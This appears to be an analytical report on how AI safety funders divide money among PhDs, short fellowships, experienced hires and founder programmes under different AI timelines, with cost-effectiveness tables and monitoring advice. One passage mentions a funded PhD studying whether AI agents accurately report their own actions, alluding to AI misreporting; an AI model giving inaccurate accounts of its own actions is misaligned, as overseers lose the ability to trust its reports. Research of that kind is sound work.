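Funders paid for short training as well as PhDs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* describes a programme that trained people in AI or biosecurity policy and matched them with organisations for full-time fellowships. That one cohort cost 56% more than the PhD class Open Philanthropy announced three months later. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists about $318,000 in funding for ARENA in July 2024 and more than three times as much six months later.

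Academics also kept getting money. Open Philanthropy noted in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, but it had not ruled out slow investments. Its request for proposals that year still offered start-up packages for new professors, whose first doctoral students would graduate about seven years later.

### Looking for founders instead of waiting for applications

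The clearest change since then is in how Coefficient Giving finds projects to fund. In late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by the head of its AI governance team, described "active grantmaking". Staff decide which project is missing, look for someone who could lead it, and persuade that person to take the money. The stated reason was that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done, such as advising governments in neglected countries or building technology to verify AI treaties.

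By spring 2026, the same team was also giving shorter timelines as a reason. While recruiting grantmakers, it said it had shifted more effort to finding founders as its timelines shortened, because important gaps still had no good applicants. It had closed a request for proposals to free up staff. This was probably Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, which had a January deadline and also covered training and mentorship programmes.

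A shortage of staff can explain why the funder closed its open call, but not why its staff then did active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. A funder that only wanted to save time would have kept the open call and stopped headhunting. This funder must have thought the missing projects were worth the extra effort. Shorter timelines are a plausible reason, since a gap that might close on its own in five years is a much bigger problem if only three years may remain. But the lack of good applications was already a sufficient reason in 2025.

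The staff shortage dates back to at least 2023, when *New roles on my team* reported that all of Open Philanthropy's teams working on global catastrophic risks were badly short of capacity. The technical team had recommended about $25 million in grants the year before and thought it could easily double that with more staff. The shortage may help explain why the funder stopped choosing PhD students itself, though this is only an inference. The first four classes drew more than 1,130 applications for about $7 million in grants, or roughly $6,000 per application to review. When the funder supports a programme like MATS instead, the programme reviews the applications.

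Coefficient Giving now has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon, according to its page *Claire Zabel*. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates. From 2018 to 2024, Zabel ran the capacity-building team, which pays for much of the funder's training work. Coefficient Giving advertised openings on both that team and Zabel's current one in spring 2026, so it was still hiring people to strengthen research fields while it prepared for transformative AI to arrive early.

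Oehlsen expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, partly because of AI coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies. But she is uncertain about the timing and thinks most of her organisation's work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time. She doesn't say how much money each team controls, so outsiders can't tell whether planning for early arrival is a small addition or most of the budget.

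### Project Tailwind and the open call for training

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders. The project employs talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Oehlsen particularly wants people who now work at the leading AI companies. *About Project Tailwind* calls talented people the bottleneck to progress and argues that AI lacks the kind of safety institutions that aviation and medicine have.

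Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They can then get $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over another 18 to 36 months. Organisations with outstanding founders or a strong record can ask for $20 million to more than $200 million. Budgets can include salaries high enough to compete for top talent.

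A founder who uses both of the first two stages in full could take up to four and a half years to finish them. If the median date for transformative AI is four years away, the chance of finishing before it arrives is 46%, only slightly higher than the 42% for a student starting a five-year PhD. The comparison is harsh, because a new organisation can do useful work long before its second grant runs out, and a founder whose idea is going well can apply for the second stage after three months. Still, some of Tailwind's larger grants will be useful only if transformative AI doesn't arrive very early.

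Tailwind also relies on long training that others have paid for, since it looks for people with deep research expertise or experience building security-critical systems or companies. Outside Tailwind, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation. A funder can move that fast only because universities have spent decades training mathematicians. If transformative AI comes late, someone will have to keep training such people, which a funder that mostly recruits them doesn't do.

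Newcomers can still apply to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which accepts applications at any time and aims to decide most of them within three months. It pays for courses, fellowships, bootcamps, events and career advice, and has funded MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps. It is unlikely to fund a laboratory's general research but may fund a training programme the laboratory runs. Grants average around $300,000 and often last several years, according to UC Santa Cruz.

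The call refers to transformative progress in "the coming decades", while Oehlsen writes about the next few years. This mismatch might reflect a real difference between the teams or just outdated wording, so I wouldn't conclude much from it.

A larger pool of good applicants is another reason to spend more on training, because it makes funding an additional place better value. This reason doesn't depend on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its first request for proposals on effective careers drew so many good applications that it funded far more than it had planned. It gave about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people move into high-impact careers, including careers outside AI.

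### Hazell's case for talent programmes

Julian Hazell argued for talent programmes in August 2025, while he was working at Open Philanthropy. His argument doesn't depend on transformative AI arriving soon.

Hazell favoured training because fellowships cost little and fellows might go on to train others. He also argued that it is a robust bet when nobody is sure what the field should do. In 2020 and 2021, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser had written that one of the main things holding back AI governance was that it was unclear which intermediate goals to pursue. Hazell thought this had improved since then, but not enough. Capable people can switch to a better project if their first turns out to be the wrong one, so funding them is less risky than funding one specific project.

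The argument about uncertainty supports spending on people, but it doesn't favour fellowships over PhDs, because a doctoral graduate can also change projects and may have learned more about choosing between them. The argument that people can train others doesn't favour fellowships either, and training takes time to produce results, so it is worth less if AI comes early. Only the low cost clearly favours short programmes. Hazell had also noticed at least four jumps in applications in about a year at safety organisations that run fellowships.

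In the comments on Hazell's post, Michael Dickens was sceptical about Horizon, a policy fellowship that Hazell recommended to smaller donors. Dickens accepted that its fellows were talented and got important jobs, but worried that they might not use those jobs to reduce existential risk. He thought their public work was the best evidence on this. tlevin, who had also recommended Horizon, replied that the main things to measure were where fellows went soon afterwards and how good they were. Much of the evidence on how good they were couldn't be shared, and tlevin conceded that this was "not an especially epistemically satisfying answer".

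I think Dickens has the stronger argument. Public output is a poor measure for policy staff, who do much of their work in private, but a job title doesn't show whether someone used the job well. A funder could ask former fellows' colleagues in confidence which decisions the fellows influenced, and publish a summary.

Holly Elmore objected that recruiting for Anthropic is bad, so some talent programmes might have a negative return. Dickens thought this was a fair concern and answered with figures for MATS alumni, of whom 80% worked on AI safety, 10% worked on making AI more capable and 27% worked at AI companies. If safety work counts as good and capabilities work as bad, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as one safety worker does good.

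The answer changes if someone thinks, as Elmore may, that safety staff at AI companies do harm too. On that view, if all of the 10% are at AI companies, 27% of alumni do harm and 63% do good, and the break-even ratio falls from 8 to 2.3. Neither ratio accounts for people who would have joined those companies without MATS. Hazell replied briefly that people from talent programmes can go into many roles outside government and AI companies, which is true but doesn't settle how many of them should.

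### The Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller, and individuals could apply to it directly. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it.

In late 2021 the fund was still willing to make very long-term bets. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $250,000 for a student from Belgium to take a four-year biology degree in California, in the hope that he would later help prevent a biological catastrophe. That was about 12% of what the fund paid out in half a year. Bergal, who assessed the application, worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

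Adam Gleave assessed a grant request from a Columbia computer science student in the final year of his PhD. The student had changed advisers to work on whether AI agents can accurately report their own actions, and his new adviser had no grant to support him. The fund gave him $90,000. This looks like a better use of money than many full PhD fellowships, because the student was close to finishing and clearly needed the money.

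The fund's next report covers January 2022 to April 2023, when it paid out about $12.2 million. The table is a rough count of the grants listed in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Many grants mix study with research, some went to people outside AI safety, and 52 grantees asked to be left out.

| Kind of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills or changing career | About 50 | About $1.1 million |
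| Other fellowships, internships and research camps | 7 | $0.67 million |
| Continuing research that began at MATS | 7 | $0.46 million |
| Doctoral study | 16 | $0.44 million |
| MATS itself | 2 | $0.34 million |

The fund spent more on helping former MATS fellows continue their research than on MATS itself. This supports counting funding for the months after a fellowship as part of the fellowship's cost, although that money also paid for research.

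Most of the doctoral grants supplemented other funding. Half were under $9,000, for things like equipment or living costs, and the largest was $139,000 for 25 months of dissertation work. The average grant across all types was about $37,000, so funding one full PhD would have cost as much as several grants of that size. A fund of this size would tend to favour short training whatever its managers believed about AI.

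One student received $63,259 towards a PhD in "Safe and Trusted AI". The UK government funds a doctoral training centre with that name at King's College London and Imperial College London. A public centre like this has to plan for several intakes of students, each on a degree of about four years. It offers the field some stability, but it can't redirect its money within months as Coefficient Giving can.

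Money became the fund's main constraint soon afterwards. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, just as donations fell. Bergal and colleagues raised their standard to a level that 28% of their earlier 2022 grants would have failed, and put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met it. The fund had accepted about half of the applications that passed a first screening, but Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it accepted 24% in the following 11 months. The fund became more selective because it was short of money, not because of shorter timelines.

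The LTFF closed in 2026 for different reasons. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now offered similar grants, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that some of their favourite grants were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The post mentions fast AI progress but doesn't argue that training people takes too long.

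EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of less than $150,000 to early-stage projects. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to find and train people but too few organisations to make good use of a coming influx of money. It wants to answer applicants quickly, because people who can't get funding in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD.

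### How much of the change AI timelines explain

In 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors. That is nearly a sixfold increase, about the same as the growth in its AI spending since 2024. If shorter timelines were the main reason its AI spending grew, its giving to causes with no AI deadline should have grown much less.

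The comparison is rough because Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge and the two figures cover different periods. Still, it suggests that the AI budget would have grown a great deal even if timelines had not changed.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because rapid AI progress both persuades funders that transformative AI may come soon and makes people who own shares in AI companies rich. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Oehlsen also expects a wave of new donations, and argues that organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. That gives even a funder who expects transformative AI in 2045 a reason to support them in 2026.

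Short timelines probably explain much of the hurry and some of the shift toward funding founders. They explain why a funder short of staff would create a separate team for scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early, and they fit its preference for people who can start immediately. There is much less reason to think they explain the decline in PhD funding. Open Philanthropy's fellowship ended and the Future of Life Institute paused its own, but neither funder said that students would finish too late. Both fellowships may have had weak results, but neither funder has published an evaluation showing this.

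Smaller donors should be careful about treating these choices as expert agreement that short training is better, because the people who made them overlap a great deal. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, where she also ran the call for the last PhD class. Both funders' support for MATS is therefore weaker evidence than if two separate groups had reached the same view. Coefficient Giving is also mainly short of staff time, which a small donor may have plenty of. A donor who knows an excellent doctoral student with a good adviser and no funding could reasonably pay for that PhD, even if a funder with $1 billion to spend would never find the time to do so.

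## Dividing a budget among the options and checking the results

Suppose a charity has $10 million to spend on people who will do AI safety work. It could pay for about 116 short fellowships, 100 doctoral students who are two years from finishing, 40 new doctoral students, 33 experienced hires for their first year, or start-up packages for ten professors.

The unit for comparing the options is a year of work by an ordinary trained researcher, done before transformative AI arrives and within 15 years of the grant. In the table, "measured" means somebody recorded the figure, "inferred" means it follows from published figures, and "assumed" means it is a guess. The last column is calculated from the delays, for medians of 4, 12 and 24 years.

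| Option | Cost each | Starts useful work | Reaches full output | Value per year from then on | Chance of reaching full output in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student already enrolled | $100,000 (measured at one university) | 6 months (assumed) | 2.5 years (inferred) | 1.6 (assumed) | 65%, 87%, 93% |
| Short fellowship with extension | $86,000 (inferred) | 6 months (inferred) | 2.5 years (assumed) | 1.2 (assumed) | 65%, 87%, 93% |
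| Experienced hire | $300,000 for the first year (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) | 1 year (inferred) | 2 (assumed) | 84%, 94%, 97% |
| New PhD student | $250,000 (measured at one university) | 1 year (inferred) | 6 years (inferred) | 1.6 (assumed) | 35%, 71%, 84% |
| New professor | $1 million (assumed) | 1 year (inferred) | 7 years, when the first students graduate (inferred) | 1.6 per graduate (assumed) | 30%, 67%, 82% |

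The PhD costs come from the University of Alabama at Birmingham School of Engineering's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), which puts the cost to a grant of a doctoral student at $50,588 a year, including stipend, tuition and insurance. Other universities charge far more. Carnegie Mellon University's *2025-2026 Cost of Attendance* lists tuition of $51,250 a year for a computer science PhD, so five years with a $40,000 annual stipend would cost about $456,000.

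The values in the fifth column assume that a research lead is worth three ordinary researchers, and that 10% of fellows, 30% of PhD graduates and 50% of experienced hires become leads. The 10% figure roughly matches the share of MATS alumni who have helped found an organisation or team. The values also assume that everyone works at half output until they reach full output.

The professor's row uses the same assumptions about students, departures and outside funding as the earlier faculty example. The professor's own research counts as one ordinary researcher's, because the total already includes the students' work.

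The most important input is the share of people who do safety work only because of the money. Nobody has measured it for any of these options, so the example assumes 25% for all of them. For the professor, the 25% is the share of the whole group's safety work that wouldn't have happened without the grant.

When the median is 12 years away, a new PhD student can expect 4.1 years of study before the deadline, which count as 2.0 years at half output. She can also expect 5.0 years of work after graduating, which count as 7.9 at 1.6 each. The total is 10.0 after rounding. Forty students, a quarter of whom are additional, therefore produce about 100 extra years of research.

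| $10 million spent on one option | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away | Median 24 years away | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students already enrolled | 150 | 330 | 410 | 300 |
| Short fellowships | 140 | 300 | 370 | 270 |
| Experienced hires | 76 | 150 | 190 | 140 |
| New PhD students | 40 | 100 | 130 | 90 |
| New professors | 33 | 92 | 120 | 82 |

The options rank in the same order in every column. A fellow and a new PhD student are worth almost the same at the two later medians, but the fellowship ranks higher because the same money funds nearly three times as many fellows.

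A model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also ranks PhD funding low. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that funding a talented scientist for one year produces about five times as much research per dollar as funding a PhD student for five years. But the model counts an hour of a student's work as worth a tenth of a scientist's, and it leaves out research done after the funding ends, which is the main reason to pay for a PhD. It also assumes research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. Adding that loss to the example would raise the fellowship's advantage over a new PhD from 3.0 to 4.0 times at the 12-year median.

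The example leaves out the large cost of people's salaries after the grant ends, because it assumes that somebody else pays them. That is reasonable for a small charity, but a funder that supports much of the field will end up paying many of those salaries itself. If former fellows and PhD graduates each cost $150,000 a year, and the funder pays for the additional ones, the fellowship's advantage falls from 3.5 to 1.6 times at the 4-year median and from 3.0 to 1.1 times at the 12-year median. At 24 years the two are nearly equal. Large funders therefore have more reason than small ones to care about when transformative AI will arrive.

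### Where the ranking changes

The two most uncertain inputs are the share of people who are additional and the value of a research lead. The next table shows the additional share each option would need to match a fellowship programme where that share is 25%.

| Option | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away | Median 24 years away | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students already enrolled | 23% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
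| Experienced hires | 46% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| New PhD students | 87% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| New professors | Over 100% | 80% | 75% | 81% |

Experienced hires overtake fellowships if they are about twice as likely to be people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. A charity can probably achieve this by paying only for people from outside the field. Enrolled students fall behind if the money moves slightly fewer of them into safety, which could easily happen. For example, Carnegie Mellon fully supports every computer science PhD student in good standing, so a donor's stipend there may only replace the university's money.

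Funding new PhD students matches a good fellowship programme only if a very high share of the students are additional. To match a poor programme, where only one fellow in ten is additional, the share must be 35% at the 4-year median and about 30% at the other medians. A charity could reach that by looking for students who have a safety project and a willing adviser but no money for the project.

Placing a higher value on research leads does little to strengthen the case for funding PhDs. Funding one new PhD student costs as much as funding 2.9 fellows. If 10% of fellows become leads, those fellows produce an expected 0.29 leads, compared with 0.30 from the PhD student, and they become leads sooner. The higher value favors PhDs only if fellowships rarely produce leads. Even if fellowships never did, a lead would have to be worth about 13 ordinary researchers under the equal mixture for the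 PhD to be the better use of the money. If the PhD money were also twice as likely to change someone's career, a lead worth five would be enough.

A charity that wants to settle the question should therefore find out how many former fellows now lead research. Explaining why fellows might not do so is harder. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the share of fellows with a strong tendency to create new research directions seems to have fallen as the programme grew, though the number of such fellows has probably risen.

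### Why one option shouldn't get the whole budget

The totals assume that funding the hundredth person is as good a use of money as funding the first. This is most clearly wrong for enrolled students, because there may not be 100 who have two years left, would be good at safety research and need a grant to switch.

For fellowships, the evidence so far is more encouraging. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 120 got offers. Application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in earlier fellows' ratings, so the 50 applicants just below the cutoff might do nearly as well as the 50 just above it. But mentors may rate fellows relative to their current cohort, which would hide a slow decline in quality.

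At least at MATS, there were also more than enough willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to have 80 places. It has since become more selective, accepting 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Less selective programmes may already be using mentors MATS turned down.

Returns may fall sooner after the fellowship, when people look for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June, with about four of them (6%) open to people early in their careers. The count leaves out the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs, so the real number is higher. But it would have to be many times higher to employ most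 of the fellows, and the main obstacle to hiring them is the shortage of people to supervise them.

A more sensible division of the $10 million would pay for fellowships and also for some of the people their graduates will need:

| Use | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short fellowships with extensions | $4 million | 46 |
| Experienced hires from outside the field who will supervise | $2.5 million | 8 |
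| Students already enrolled who switch to safety | $2 million | 20 |
| New PhD students | $1 million | 4 |
| Funded leave, computing and follow-up | $0.5 million | |

If each of the eight new supervisors can eventually guide four juniors, together they can guide 32. That is close to the 35 or so fellows who would stay in the field if MATS's placement rate held.

If returns are constant, this split gives about 210 extra years of research under the equal mixture, while spending everything on fellowships gives 270. But if supervisors and jobs run out after the first 50 fellows, so that each additional fellow adds half as much research, spending everything on fellowships gives only about 190. The halving is an invented figure, and a charity that thinks good supervision is plentiful should put more into fellowships.

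The new PhDs are harder to justify on these numbers. The split includes them because fellowships rely on senior researchers who trained through slower routes, and every funder can draw on that supply without adding to it. One charity's $1 million won't change the supply much, so if most other funders are already paying for PhDs, the charity can spend the money elsewhere.

The split includes no professor because one start-up package would use a tenth of the budget and commit that money for years. An exceptional candidate could justify the expense, particularly if the department would otherwise hire someone outside safety.

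### Keeping commitments adjustable

Promising four students five years of support commits the full $1 million at once. A charity could instead renew each award every year and promise 12 months' notice before stopping. At the first renewal, it would still owe the students their second year of support, but it could spend the remaining $600,000 elsewhere.

This flexibility is risky for the students. Someone living on a $30,000 stipend can't save much in case it ends, and may not find another funder mid-degree. A student who has to impress a funder every year may also choose safe projects with quick results, which defeats the purpose of training a research lead. The department can remove much of the risk by promising in writing to take over the funding if the grant ends. If it won't, the charity should guarantee more years of funding.

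Cutting off existing students is rarely a good response when the forecast moves to an earlier date. A student three years into a PhD needs about $100,000 for the last two years, the same as the enrolled students at the top of the ranking. The charity gets more from stopping new awards and funding current students until they finish, unless a student has left safety research or would finish equally well with other funding.

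Reviews also take staff time. Coefficient Giving says it can't investigate every grantee's new funding needs every few months, and it expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. A charity with $10 million may have only part of one person's time, so one short review a year is probably the most it can do well.

Funded leave is more flexible and requires students to give up less. If a safety team needs help for six months, perhaps to test a system before its release, the charity could pay a student's salary while the university holds their place. The leave delays graduation, so for a student with two years left, the urgent work has to be about 1.3 times as valuable as an ordinary researcher's work at the 4-year median, and 1.5 times at the 12-year median. An ordinary internship may not meet that standard. The student should agree on a return date with their adviser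 before leaving, and anyone on a student visa needs to check that the leave won't affect it.

### Common errors and how to spot them

If a charity's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2031 and all its grants end in 2030, it has treated the median as a deadline. Another sign of this is that nobody can say what the charity will do in 2032 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Ord warns that people hear a named year as a prediction, and may dismiss whoever named it if the year passes uneventfully. A charity that has told its grantees to expect transformative AI before 2032 could lose their trust in the same way.

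If a programme reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety but gives no comparison group, it is treating every placement as a result of the programme. MATS openly treats its analysis of 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey as an upper bound on its impact, because of who tends to reply. A charity can ask programmes for a comparison group. MATS, for example, could follow the roughly 63 applicants it put on its waiting list for summer 2026 alongside the people who only just got offers.

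If a programme adds places faster than mentors, each fellow gets less of a mentor's time. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. The ratio improved to 1.2 in summer 2026, but it can mislead if new mentors are themselves recent fellows. Longer job searches and more people taking a second fellowship are later signs that places are growing faster than mentors. MATS now has a residency for up to 30 people a year, which could help some of them but could also become a place to wait for a job.

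The last error is abandoning all slow work after one forecast. Ord notes that between 2023 and March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier. Kokotajlo's then moved sharply earlier during 2026. A charity that cancelled its PhD awards in 2023 because of his forecast would now have no fourth-year students, who are among the most useful people it could have. A sign of this error is that a charity changes its whole budget within weeks of a single forecast, before checking whether anyone with different evidence has also moved. Forethought points out that delaying some work for later scenarios does harm. For example, when a university admits students only once a year, missing a round means waiting another year.

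### What to record and when to change the split

Before it gives anyone money, the charity should record what each applicant says they will do if it turns them down, and keep its ranking of those it nearly funded. At each follow-up date, it should look up both the applicants it funded and those it nearly funded, including people who don't reply.

| Time after the grant | What to record | Decision it can inform |
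|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Whether the person has started; what they work on; hours with a supervisor each month; actual cost; what the near misses are doing | Whether to fix supervision or stop adding places |
| 24 months | Current job and how long it took to find; who chose the latest research question; the supervisor's opinion of that choice; whether a hire came from another safety team | How to divide the next round of money |
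| 60 months | Who leads research and how many people they supervise; whether others have used their results; who left the field and why; for professors, students joined, graduated and working on safety | Whether slow routes produced the leads they promised |

If the median time until transformative AI is four years, the six-month results have a 92% chance of arriving first, the 24-month results a 71% chance and the five-year results a 42% chance. A charity that expects transformative AI early should therefore decide in advance what it would change after seeing the six-month results.

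New forecasts should change the split less often than one might expect. For a charity that weights the three medians equally, raising the earliest one's weight from one-third to two-thirds increases the fellowship's advantage over a new PhD only from 3.0 to 3.1 times. A reasonable rule would be to recalculate when the chance of no transformative AI by 2033 moves by at least 10 percentage points in two forecasts that rely on different evidence. Charities should also recalculate if a pause in AI development is enforced.

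About a third of a new PhD student's value comes from work during the degree if the median forecast date for transformative AI is four years away, and about 60% if it is two years away. With a two-year median, the charity should change the kind of PhD award it makes rather than make fewer of the same kind. It should fund only people whose first project would be worth paying for on its own.

Automation could justify a bigger change to the budget than any forecast could. Once a year, the charity could give a few fellowship projects to AI agents as well as to fellows, with a senior researcher supervising both, and ask a panel to judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the agents do as well for less money in two rounds, the charity should move money from fellowship places that mainly teach people to run experiments to supervisors and computing. Forethought expects that it could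 eventually be much easier to hire large numbers of AI workers than people, because once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as it likes. That is a reason to keep some money unspent, but only if the charity has staff who can spend it quickly.

Fewer job offers for former fellows would be an earlier warning. If the share who find a safety job within six months falls in two cohorts running, the charity should ask employers why before paying for another round. Employers may have too few supervisors, in which case they would need more senior hires, or AI may be doing the junior work, in which case fellows would need different training.
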